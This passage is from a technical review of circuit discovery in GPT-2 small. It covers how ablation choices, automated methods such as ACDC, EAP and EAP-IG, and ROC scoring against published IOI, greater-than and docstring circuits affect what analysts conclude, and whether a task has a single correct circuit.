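|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
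| IOI | Mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | Mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixed version on the grounds that the published explanation of IOI does not involve the place or the object. If only the names matter, changing the rest should do no harm. But the matched version is closer to what the circuits' discoverers claimed, and even there the worst IOI pair is more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. On a prompt about Stephen and Jacob that ends "Jacob gave a necklace to", the model predicts "Stephen" and the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence.

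Many of the worst IOI prompts involve kisses or necklaces, and a breakdown by object showed that the circuit does especially badly on these. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they did not test this. The dataset has only eight objects, and four of the ten worst mixed pairs are about a basketball, so romance cannot be the full explanation. The greater-than circuit held up much better, matching the model's top prediction on all ten of its worst mixed pairs.

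They also worked out how many prompts such a check needs. Suppose a researcher wants an upper bound on the $p$-th percentile of the divergence, draws $n$ independent samples and takes the $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$-th smallest as the estimate $\hat{x}_p$, where $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin. The estimate is too low only if at least that many samples fall below the true percentile $x_p$, and the number that do follows a binomial distribution. So

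$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \geq x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n, p\big)$$

1,049 samples are enough to estimate the 99th percentile with $\epsilon = 0.005$ and 95% confidence, so it is practical to report a high percentile alongside an average. The maximum has no such guarantee, because a larger sample can always include a worse case.

### The same search with 15,840 settings

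The tests so far all evaluated circuits that people had already found. Automatic methods require the same kinds of choices during the search, so the choices also affect which circuit is found. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much these choices change what an analyst would report. Mahale also develops Glassbox, software that supports the kind of reporting the study tests.

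Mahale used GPT-2 small, the IOI task and the code library that Miller and colleagues released, and took every option from a published implementation. The table lists the seven choices and the number of options for each. Not every combination exists, because two of the seven kinds of ablation do not use corrupted prompts. The flip rate, defined below, explains the last column.

| Choice | Options | Flip rate if all analysts agree on this choice |
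|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Kind of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective that guides the search | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Mahale registered the plan, which had 18,480 combinations, or specifications, before the main run. One search objective crashed every time because of an error in the library, which left 15,840. For 8,279 of those (52.3%), no circuit satisfied the threshold rule. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

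Fixed code then turned each circuit into a simple claim, without using a language model. Each claim consists of the part of the network where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). All nine possible claims occurred.

| Layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
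| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random lead to different claims. If $n_c$ specifications lead to claim $c$, out of $N$ in total, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The rate came to 73.2%, with a 95% interval from 72.5% to 73.8%. With nine claims, it cannot exceed about 89%. Under the two most common claims, one analyst would report a distributed mechanism in the early layers and another a sparse mechanism in the late layers.

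Agreeing on the metric reduces the flip rate more than agreeing on any other single choice, but the rate is still 59.4%. Different choices matter for the claim and for the circuit's size. The combination of ablation and corrupted prompts explains 78.8% of the variation in size, while the metric explains 0.7%.

The circuits share few edges. The median pair has 4% of its combined edges in common, although the average overlap of 14% is about 45 times what chance would give for circuits of 200 edges. Two circuits both get a prompt right or both get it wrong 60% of the time, which is almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.015). Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

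### Circuit size and random circuits

Much of the disagreement between analysts comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.5%, and to 27.1% when the claim mentioned only the layers. This is a larger drop than any of the seven choices produces. Circuit size also affects how to interpret the contradiction between early and late layers, because almost all of the early claims come from large circuits and most of the late ones from small circuits.

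The 27.5% is an average over very different cases. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim as others of their size, so they contributed no disagreement. These circuits contain between 15% and 31% of the model's 32,491 edges, and where they mostly lie is not very informative. At the smaller sizes, the flip rate ranged from 34% to 58%. For circuits of 2,000 edges or fewer, the ones small enough for a person to study, the rate is about 45% when weighted in the same way as the 27.5%.

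Mahale also generated random circuits of the same sizes as a baseline. Among circuits of the same size, the random ones disagreed 42.3% of the time and the discovered ones 27.5%. The discovered circuits were more consistent than the random ones at every size up to 200 edges, and less consistent from 500 to 2,000 edges. Over all sizes together, the random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, which misleadingly makes the discovered circuits look less consistent than chance. The pooled rate is misleading because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLPs and so always produces the same claim.

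The discarded specifications also complicate the 73.2%. The threshold rule rejected 0.3% of the specifications that used comprehensiveness as the metric, but 63.0% of those that used KL divergence, 67.9% of those that used the logit difference and 77.9% of those that used sufficiency. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%. An analyst who finds no circuit also disagrees with one who does, and counting "no circuit" as a tenth claim would make the flip rate about 67%.

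The largest uncertainty is whether any of this carries over to other models and tasks. When Mahale published the study in August 2026, a smaller replication on Pythia-160m was planned but had not run. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, offer some evidence from a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They ran seven versions of a gradient-based search on three tasks. On IOI, one version's circuit shared only 7% of its edges with the median circuit. But these IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor circuits.

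### Circuits as regulatory evidence

Mahale turns circuits into claims because of the EU AI Act. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to draw up technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into service, so that authorities can check whether it complies. Annex IV lists the contents, including "the general logic of the AI system" and an assessment of the measures that help people interpret its outputs. These passages do not mention circuits, and nobody uses GPT-2 small for high-risk decisions. Mahale asks what a circuit would be worth if a provider chose to file one.

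The duties are not yet in force. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The documentation for Glassbox still gives August 2026 as the start date.

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim is fit to file. The provider lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, runs them all, and finds the share of settings that lead to the commonest claim. If that share is $\pi^*$, the claim passes at tolerance $\alpha$ when

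$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

For IOI, $\pi^*$ is 41.1%, below the 80% required at the loosest tolerance. Even the vaguest statement Mahale tried, which was meant for a person affected by a decision and had only two possible versions, reached only 72.9%.

Under this rule, a regulator does not have to decide which analyst is right. But the provider draws up the list of settings, so a short list of similar ones would raise $\pi^*$. The rule also measures agreement rather than truth, and analysts agree more easily on vague claims. In Mahale's data, circuits with 10,000 edges would pass at every tolerance, although a claim about nearly a third of the model's connections explains very little. The rule would therefore need a limit on circuit size and a separate test of whether the claim is true.

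### What a fixed protocol would settle

If the problem is that analysts make different choices, they could agree to use the same prompts, ablation, metric and threshold, and compare only scores from that protocol. Benchmarks for discovery methods already work roughly like this. Mahale's figures are not evidence against the idea, because they come from fixing one choice at a time, whereas a protocol would fix all of them.

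Testing two circuits for the same task in the same model with the same protocol makes the comparison fair, because a difference in their scores cannot come from a difference in the test. But their ranking may hold only for that protocol. In the results of Seth and colleagues, one IOI circuit would score higher than another under a protocol based on corrupted prompts, but lower under one based on zeros or averages.

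Even with agreed settings, the circuit found still varies with the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues kept the search settings fixed and redrew the prompts 100 times from the same dataset, with replacement. On average across three models and three tasks, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of their combined edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this overlap is above 80%. Mahale's finding that the seed hardly matters does not contradict the low overlap, because Mahale compared the seed with six choices that vary much more.

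A protocol also cannot correct a test that is wrong for the purpose. If every laboratory used mean ablation on the prompts with two mentions of "Mary", they would all score the IOI circuit at about 129%, and they would all be measuring S2 hacking. Ablating with values from other prompts tests whether the sports-players circuit can overcome a wrong answer, while ablating with averages tests whether it can produce the right one, so using either method for every task would not make the scores mean the same thing.

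Another option is to vary the settings and keep the edges that appear under all of them. *CIRCUS* (2026) records how often each edge appears across a range of settings, which separates these edges from those that depend on the analyst's choices. The frequencies still depend on which settings are included, and the experiments cover only models with one to two billion parameters on short factual prompts.

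## How are automatic discovery methods scored against published circuits, and what does a high score show?

Automatic discovery methods return a list of heads or edges, and a researcher then has to judge the list. The usual check is to count how many of its entries belong to a circuit that people found by hand. A good score means that the method ranks the known components above most of the others, but it doesn't mean that the circuit works. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found a circuit in GPT-2 small that contains at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit and reproduces none of the model's performance. (Michael Hanna also led the work on the greater-than circuit.)

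### How ACDC searches

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, automates the slowest part of what people do by hand, which is patching one connection after another and discarding those that don't matter. The researcher still chooses the task, the clean and corrupted prompts and the level of detail, and sets a threshold $\tau$. ACDC then starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output:

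1. It takes the output node and lists the edges that feed it.
2. It switches one of these edges to its value on the corrupted prompt and runs the model.
3. If the switch raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions by less than $\tau$, the edge stays switched for the rest of the search. Otherwise ACDC restores it.
4. After testing every edge into that node, it moves one node further back, and continues until it reaches the input.

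If $H$ is the set of edges that remain and $D(H)$ is the average KL divergence between the full model and $H$, ACDC removes edge $e$ when

$$D(H \setminus e) - D(H) < \tau$$

A larger $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. Because the threshold applies to each removal separately, small errors can add up. A thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.001 would all pass a threshold of 0.005, but together they would raise it by 1.

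The order in which ACDC tests edges can also change the circuit it finds. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC discarded the edge of the head it tested first, because removing it changed nothing. That made the other head essential, so ACDC kept it. The resulting circuit works but is missing half of the mechanism. ACDC can miss backup heads for the same reason.

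ACDC has to run the model for every edge it tests. A search on IOI took eight minutes on a fast GPU when each head counted as a single node, but searches that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

### Estimating all the edges at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these thousands of runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score an edge by how much its value differs between the two prompts, multiplied by how steeply the metric $L$ responds to a small change in that value:

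$$\text{score}(e) = (z_{\text{corr}} - z_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \nabla_e L(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $z_{\text{clean}}$ and $z_{\text{corr}}$ are the values that the edge carries on the two prompts, and $\nabla_e L$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to that value on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give these quantities for every edge. The method averages the scores over the prompt pairs, sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$.

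The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at the rate measured at the clean value. Suppose an edge carries a single number $x$, which is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is $L = \max(0, 1 - x)$. Patching the edge changes $L$ from 0 to 1, so the edge matters. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero.

Hanna and colleagues address this problem with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input matter. EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in $m$ different proportions and averages the gradients over the blends:

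$$\text{score}(e) = (z_{\text{corr}} - z_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e L\!\left(x_{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{k}{m}(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corr}})\right)$$

With $m = 5$, the gradients in the example are taken at $x$ = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is −1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so the average is −0.4 and the score is (0 − 2) × (−0.4) = 0.8, close to the true effect of 1. Hanna and colleagues found that three steps were enough on three tasks and used five to be safe.

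Blending also lets the method use KL divergence. Plain EAP can't, because on the clean prompt the model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, so the gradient is zero for every edge.

### Learning which parts to keep

Methods based on masks give every component a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and mix its clean output with its corrupted one:

$$\hat{h} = w\,h_{\text{clean}} + (1 - w)\,h_{\text{corr}}$$

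Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights together. One part of the objective keeps the model's predictions close to the original, and a penalty pushes the weights towards zero. At the end the method rounds each weight to 0 or 1, and the components with a 1 form the circuit. A stronger penalty gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues adapted an existing method of this kind, subnetwork probing, to compare with ACDC. They also compared ACDC with HISP, which ranks components by a gradient score much like EAP's, but for nodes instead of edges.

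*IBCircuit* uses the same idea but replaces $h_{\text{corr}}$ with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the component's normal output, so it doesn't need corrupted prompts. A component with a low weight passes on mostly noise.

Training the weights together should help with heads that depend on each other, but the method can still miss one of two interchangeable heads. In the tiny transformer with two sufficient heads, subnetwork probing recovered one of them along with several irrelevant nodes, and HISP recovered neither head.

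### Discovery as classification

To score these methods, Conmy and colleagues treat each edge as a yes-or-no question: is it in the reference circuit? Each run of a method then has two rates:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{reference edges returned}}{\text{all reference edges}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{other edges returned}}{\text{all other edges}}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) measures how much of the reference circuit the method finds, and the false-positive rate (FPR) measures how much of the rest it returns by mistake. Plotting TPR against FPR over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number. Perfect separation gives an area of 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

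Before scoring, someone has to turn the published diagram into a list of edges. For IOI, wherever the diagram joins two classes of heads, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in the first class to every head in the second. They also added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, for a total of 1,041 edges. For greater-than, the published description includes every earlier connection to the queries of the middle-layer heads, and these connections would have made up more than half of the circuit. They compromised by including only the early MLPs, which left 262 edges.

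The reference is tiny compared with the model's roughly 32,000 edges, so a method can return many wrong edges and still have a low false-positive rate. For example, if the reference has 1,000 edges and a method returns 1,000 edges, half of them wrong, its true-positive rate is 50%. Its false-positive rate is only 1.6%, because the 500 wrong edges are counted against the 31,000 edges outside the reference. A method that finds 900 of the 1,000 reference edges at a false-positive rate of 10% has an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, if straight lines join that point to the corners of the plot. That sounds excellent, but the method has returned 4,000 edges, and 3,100 of them are wrong.

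The problem shows up directly in precision, the share of returned edges that belong to the reference, which is 50% in the first case and 22.5% in the second. Hanna and colleagues plotted precision against recall (another name for the true-positive rate) on IOI and greater-than. EAP-IG did better than EAP on greater-than. On IOI, the two methods did similarly on edges, and the results for nodes were mixed. The imbalance is milder when heads are scored instead of edges, since 26 of the 144 heads are in the IOI circuit.

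### What ACDC recovered

The best-known result comes from the greater-than task, where ACDC returned 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of them in the published circuit. These edges included all five types of component described in the hand analysis. The precision is 100%, but the published circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found 26% of them. The result also comes from one run at one threshold, and a single point adds little to the area under a curve that covers every threshold. With the metric used in that run, the difference in probability between valid and invalid years, ACDC's area was 0.461, which is worse than guessing.

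The table gives ACDC's area for edges under four versions of the search. "Task metric" means the logit difference for IOI, the probability difference for greater-than, and a logit-based score for docstring.

| Replacement values | Metric | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| Corrupted prompt | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
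| Zero | KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.701 | 0.906 |
| Zero | Task metric | 0.447 | 0.491 | 0.929 |

On IOI, ACDC beat both other methods in the first row, but HISP beat it in the other three, with areas between 0.79 and 0.84. Which of the two looks better therefore depends on which row is reported. Conmy and colleagues concluded that the methods are very sensitive to the corrupted prompts and that ACDC is not robust.

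On the IOI task, ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads at a strict threshold of $\tau = 0.0575$. All nine are among the 26 heads in the published circuit, and they are enough to complete the task, but the other 17 are missing. At a threshold about 14 times lower, ACDC also found the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10, along with several heads that the published circuit doesn't include, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

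When the search used the logit difference, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold. Ablating a negative head raises the logit difference, so a search designed to keep that difference high discards the head. A search using KL divergence can find these heads, because ablating them moves the predictions away from the original model's, but the effect is so small that the threshold must be low. All the IOI runs used 50 prompts from one template, whereas the published circuit came from 15 templates.

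### An approximation that beat the original

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the same three tasks, again using the published circuits as ground truth. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. Since EAP also needs far less compute, they concluded that it outperforms the earlier methods.

EAP's estimates matched the effects of real patching only weakly on the docstring task ($R^2 = 0.27$), and EAP tended to overestimate those effects by about a factor of two. So EAP agreed better with the published circuits than a method that runs the actual interventions, even though it estimated the effects of those interventions poorly. We can't tell from a recovery score whether EAP's errors happened to help or whether the published circuits differ from what patching measures.

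One possible explanation is how the IOI reference was assembled, though nobody seems to have tested this. The reference links every head in a class with every head in the next, so it contains many edges that can substitute for one another. ACDC keeps only a few of these, because it discards edges when the remaining ones suffice. EAP scores all edges in the intact model, so it does not drop an edge because a similar one is already in the circuit.

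Syed and colleagues also combined the two methods. They used EAP to discard most of the docstring edges and ran ACDC on the rest, which recovered the reference circuit better than EAP alone. They add that researchers can't compute such scores for a task nobody has analysed yet, and that the circuits people find are imperfect, which makes the measurement noisier.

### High overlap without faithfulness

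Hanna and colleagues scored the edges of GPT-2 small on six tasks with EAP, EAP-IG and real activation patching, then built circuits of different sizes from each set of scores. To test the circuits directly, they ran each one with all other edges set to their corrupted values. On their scale, a circuit that scores 1 matches the full model, and one that scores 0 matches the model on the corrupted prompts.

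The smallest EAP circuit that contains at least 90% of the nodes in the published circuit had a faithfulness of 51% for greater-than and 0% for IOI. A researcher who scored the IOI circuit by the heads it recovers would have reported near-complete success.

Subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", shows how such a gap can arise. EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, because smaller ones lacked a crucial edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP. EAP also chose many heads that had no input from the rest of the circuit, and removing these left the 100- and 200-edge circuits empty. Because overlap counts every missing edge the same, EAP's circuit could still score higher on it than EAP-IG's. At around 250 edges, it shared more nodes and edges with the circuit from real patching, though EAP-IG's was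 far more faithful.

EAP-IG's advantage seems to come from ranking the most important edges more accurately. Its ranking agreed with real patching better than EAP's did only among the top 50 or so edges, and agreed less well across the whole model.

Faithfulness and overlap also diverge when researchers compare circuits for different tasks. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and measured its performance relative to the tested task's own circuit. Across all pairs, node overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86), mostly because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and near-identical ones succeed. Between these extremes, overlap predicts faithfulness poorly. The circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for naming a capital's country have a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached 0.61 on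 the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.20 on the category task, a difference that a single overlap figure can't show.

Every pair of tasks had a node overlap of at least about 0.25, even when the tasks were barely related. Part of a node-recovery score may therefore come from components that GPT-2 small uses for almost any task. Edge overlap was lower, at 0.05 to 0.15 for most pairs.

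### When the reference is the weaker circuit

Conmy and colleagues caution that the "ground truth" behind their scores is not fully reliable. Their docstring results show how much this can matter. The researchers who found the docstring circuit had suggested which edges were important but had no software to test them, so Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the edge list from that description and ran the resulting circuit. The table compares this circuit with three that ACDC found in the same four-layer model.

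| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Reference | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, guided by logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

ACDC had its highest area under the ROC curve, 0.982, on the docstring task. Yet the reference circuit for that task, when run alone, ranks a wrong argument name above the correct one. The ACDC circuit with 34 edges closely resembles the reference and makes the same error. The two larger circuits behave much more like the model, but at least 61 and 221 of their edges, respectively, are outside the reference, and ROC scoring counts all of these as mistakes.

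With a high threshold, ACDC returned head 1.0, which was not among the eight heads in the original evaluation but which the circuit's discoverers later added because it improved performance. ACDC left out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which were among the eight but turned out not to matter on these prompts. A strict comparison with the original eight would have counted these three correct choices as errors.

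The IOI reference circuit does better. On Conmy and colleagues' prompts, its logit difference was 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11. But if a discovery method found an edge that contributes to the missing 21%, that edge would count as a false positive.

Conmy and colleagues also ran two checks that need no reference circuit. On the simpler task of completing a repeated sequence in a two-layer model, they compared methods by how closely circuits of a given size matched the model. They also scrambled a model's weights so that it lost the behaviour, and ran the methods again. A method that still finds a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have is likely to report spurious circuit parts elsewhere. HISP, and subnetwork probing with zero ablation, were somewhat prone to this.

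### Recovery scores after ACDC

Scoring against published circuits became a standard part of papers on new methods. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, reported an average area under the ROC curve of 97% for recovering the heads in the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits. Their method splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen component and a part that doesn't, then follows both through the network, which takes seconds instead of hours. Besides scoring recovery, they measured faithfulness directly and compared their circuits with random ones.

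Three papers that appeared in 2026 show how the practice has continued, although each counts something different.

| Work | What it counts | Result on IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| *IBCircuit* | ROC curve over heads | Better than ACDC, subnetwork probing and attribution patching |
| *S³martCirc* | Share of published nodes found at four circuit sizes | Better than most rivals, about equal to activation patching |
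| *Beyond Patching* | Published heads among the top ten | Ten of ten, the same as EAP-IG |

*IBCircuit*, a 2025 conference paper that appeared as a preprint in February 2026, also ran the comparison on greater-than, where ACDC recovered the published heads better. The paper suggests that the task is harder for its method because many different years are correct. It also reports that its edge circuits are more faithful than those of ACDC and EAP on both tasks. So on greater-than, ACDC ranks higher on recovery and IBCircuit on faithfulness, although recovery was measured on heads and faithfulness on edges.

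In *S³martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues train a mask that also sorts components into those that transform information and those that pass it on. Their nodes include individual MLP neurons as well as heads, so the published heads are a tiny fraction of the candidates. *IBCircuit* had ranked heads successfully, but it produced no connected circuit for IOI when they ran it on GPT-2 with this larger set of nodes. Their own method found four of the eight heads in a published circuit for predicting acronyms. They argue that recovering known circuits makes the method more credible on tasks with no published circuit.

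That argument is weaker if researchers use the published circuit to choose a method's settings, because the circuit is then no longer an independent test. Zheng and colleagues also plot recovery of the IOI circuit against their method's settings, and one setting is best for both recovery and performance. Circuit size may also matter, because a larger circuit has more chances to include a published head. In their performance comparison, their IOI circuits averaged 76 nodes and those from activation patching averaged 39.

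*Beyond Patching* finds circuits without corrupted prompts. It collects the gradients of the task loss over many paraphrases, finds directions the gradients share, and ranks heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to these directions. Its ten highest-ranked heads are all in the published IOI circuit, while ten heads picked at random would include about two. EAP-IG also scored ten out of ten, so this measure doesn't distinguish the two methods, and each top ten misses 16 of the published heads.

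The same paper compares twelve tasks and identifies seven heads as specific to IOI. Six are in the published circuit, and the paper describes this match as, to the authors' knowledge, the strongest external validation available for a method of its type. Seven heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would include six or more of the circuit's 26 about once in 8,000 draws, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the six come from only three of the circuit's seven classes: S-inhibition, name mover and backup name mover. None of them detects that "John" occurs twice, and neither negative head is included. The match is good evidence that the method finds late heads that matter for IOI, but much weaker evidence that it recovers the mechanism.

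### The case for the IOI circuit as a reference

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions that show how badly rankings of single heads can mislead, but they still defend the IOI circuit as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. Their main reason is how Wang and colleagues found it. They ablated whole groups of heads, which revealed backup heads that patching one head at a time would have missed. A reference based only on single-head scores would miss the same things as the methods it is supposed to test.

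Vaidyanathan and colleagues give two further reasons. Patching with the ABC prompts exposes the heads that detect repetition, and the circuit's heads fall into classes with distinct jobs, so a researcher can check whether a new measurement gives similar results for heads of the same class. Without a labelled circuit, they could have shown only that the rankings by noising and by pure effect disagree, not which heads each ranking misses. They caution that heads in other models and tasks may not fall into such clear classes.

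The independence is only partial, however. Wang and colleagues found only the eight backup heads by group ablation. They found most of the others by path patching, the procedure that Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to automate. When ACDC finds the S-inhibition heads, the agreement shows that the automation works, but it gives less evidence that patching finds the right heads. Agreement from a method that works differently, such as the one in *Beyond Patching*, is stronger evidence of that.

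Recovery is useful as a sanity check. Head 9.9 moves the name in GPT-2 small on the usual prompts, and several kinds of experiment support this, so a method that ranks it near the bottom needs an explanation. Sometimes the explanation is that the method uses noising, which can rank even a name mover near the bottom when other heads compensate for its loss. The check is more informative when a paper reports recovery separately for each class of head, since recovering 13 of 26 heads could mean finding half of every class or missing all the negative and backup heads. It also needs the method's precision and the score of random circuits of the same size.

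ROC scoring treats every edge or head that a method returns as an error if the reference circuit lacks it. Some are errors, but others are parts that people overlooked, such as head 1.0 in the docstring model, and some may belong to a different circuit that performs the task equally well.

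## Is there one correct circuit for a task?

Scoring a discovered circuit against a reference circuit makes sense only if the task has one correct circuit. Researchers have looked for alternative circuits in language models and in networks small enough to search completely.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained very small MLPs on Boolean functions, which take true or false values and return true or false. The networks were small enough for a program to try every candidate explanation. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 18 connections, which have 262,144 possible subsets.

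They tested two strategies. The first finds a subset of the network that reproduces its behaviour, then works out which logic gates the subset implements. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for the part of the network that carries it out, meaning that changing a value there has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the network without error, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with the size of the network. These explanations described different ways of computing the same result. For example, XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A",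 which have different intermediate steps.

A later series of blog posts on similar networks explored how to choose between rival circuits. According to *poking and editing the circuits*, comparing inputs and outputs could not show which of two leading subcircuits was the better explanation. The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, reports that intervening inside the network can help.

### Two IOI circuits that share 96 edges

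Toy networks have no attention heads, and a pretrained language model might behave differently. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched for rival circuits in GPT-2 small using DiscoGP, which trains a mask over the edges. Each edge $e$ has a trainable number $l_e$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a value between 0 and 1. The training favours subgraphs that give the right answer, have few edges, and whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task.

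Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing the edges of an earlier result $R$:

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges, and each $\lambda$ sets the weight of its term. The last term grows when the search selects edges in $R$, so a second search moves away from the first.

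On IOI, this produced one subgraph with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both gave the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across the two. That is about twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. On eight other benchmarks, including docstring, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

The subgraph matches the full model less closely than "100%" suggests. Accuracy here only requires the subgraph to give "Mary" a higher probability than "John", so a logit difference of 0.01 counts as much as one of 3.5. The search also sets all other edges to zero, and Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation changes the task a circuit has to perform. Because the search rewarded difference, 4.1% measures how different two circuits can be made, not how different they usually are.

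Chen and colleagues also ran searches without the penalty, which better reflect ordinary variation. The table covers IOI in GPT-2 small. Edge Pruning is another method that trains a mask.

| Method | What varied between runs | Replacement value | Edges in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with penalty | Penalty for reuse | Zero | 4.1% (two runs) |
| DiscoGP | Random seed | Zero | 18.5% (two runs) |
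| Edge Pruning, trained on the right answer | Random seed | Corrupted prompt | 6.4% (least similar pair) |
| Edge Pruning, trained to match all predictions | Random seed | Corrupted prompt | 34.0% (least similar pair) |
| ACDC | Order of heads within a layer | Zero | 4.3% (all runs) |
| ACDC | Order of heads within a layer | Corrupted prompt | 28.6% (all runs) |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, since some come from comparing two runs and others from comparing many. But searches clearly find different circuits even when they are not rewarded for doing so. The circuits are more alike when the search has to match the model's whole set of predictions, or when the ablated edges carry values from another prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute the first effect to edges that preserve the model's general output but have little to do with the task. It could equally mean that choosing between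 two names is too easy a test to narrow down the circuit.

### A circuit with three edges

Across 20 DiscoGP runs with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one subgraph, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues treat such a small intersection as evidence against a common core, but 20 random subgraphs of this size would almost certainly share no edges, and with these 11 edges alone the model chose the right name on more than 90% of prompts.

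An exhaustive search within the 11 found a three-edge circuit with an accuracy of 86.7%. The edges run from the input to the first MLP, from the first MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. This route is odd because 10.7 is a negative head that lowers the logit of "Mary" in the intact model.

The head's known behaviour suggests an explanation, though this is only an inference. With every other edge at zero, the head's queries and keys carry no information about the prompt, so it should attend equally to all positions. A head that suppresses whatever it attends to would then suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. The circuit would be solving IOI by penalising repeated words, without name movers.

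Chen and colleagues also cut these edges in the full model. Cutting any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But the three edges form one chain, so the first cut already breaks that route. The damage from the second cut must involve other routes that use the same edges.

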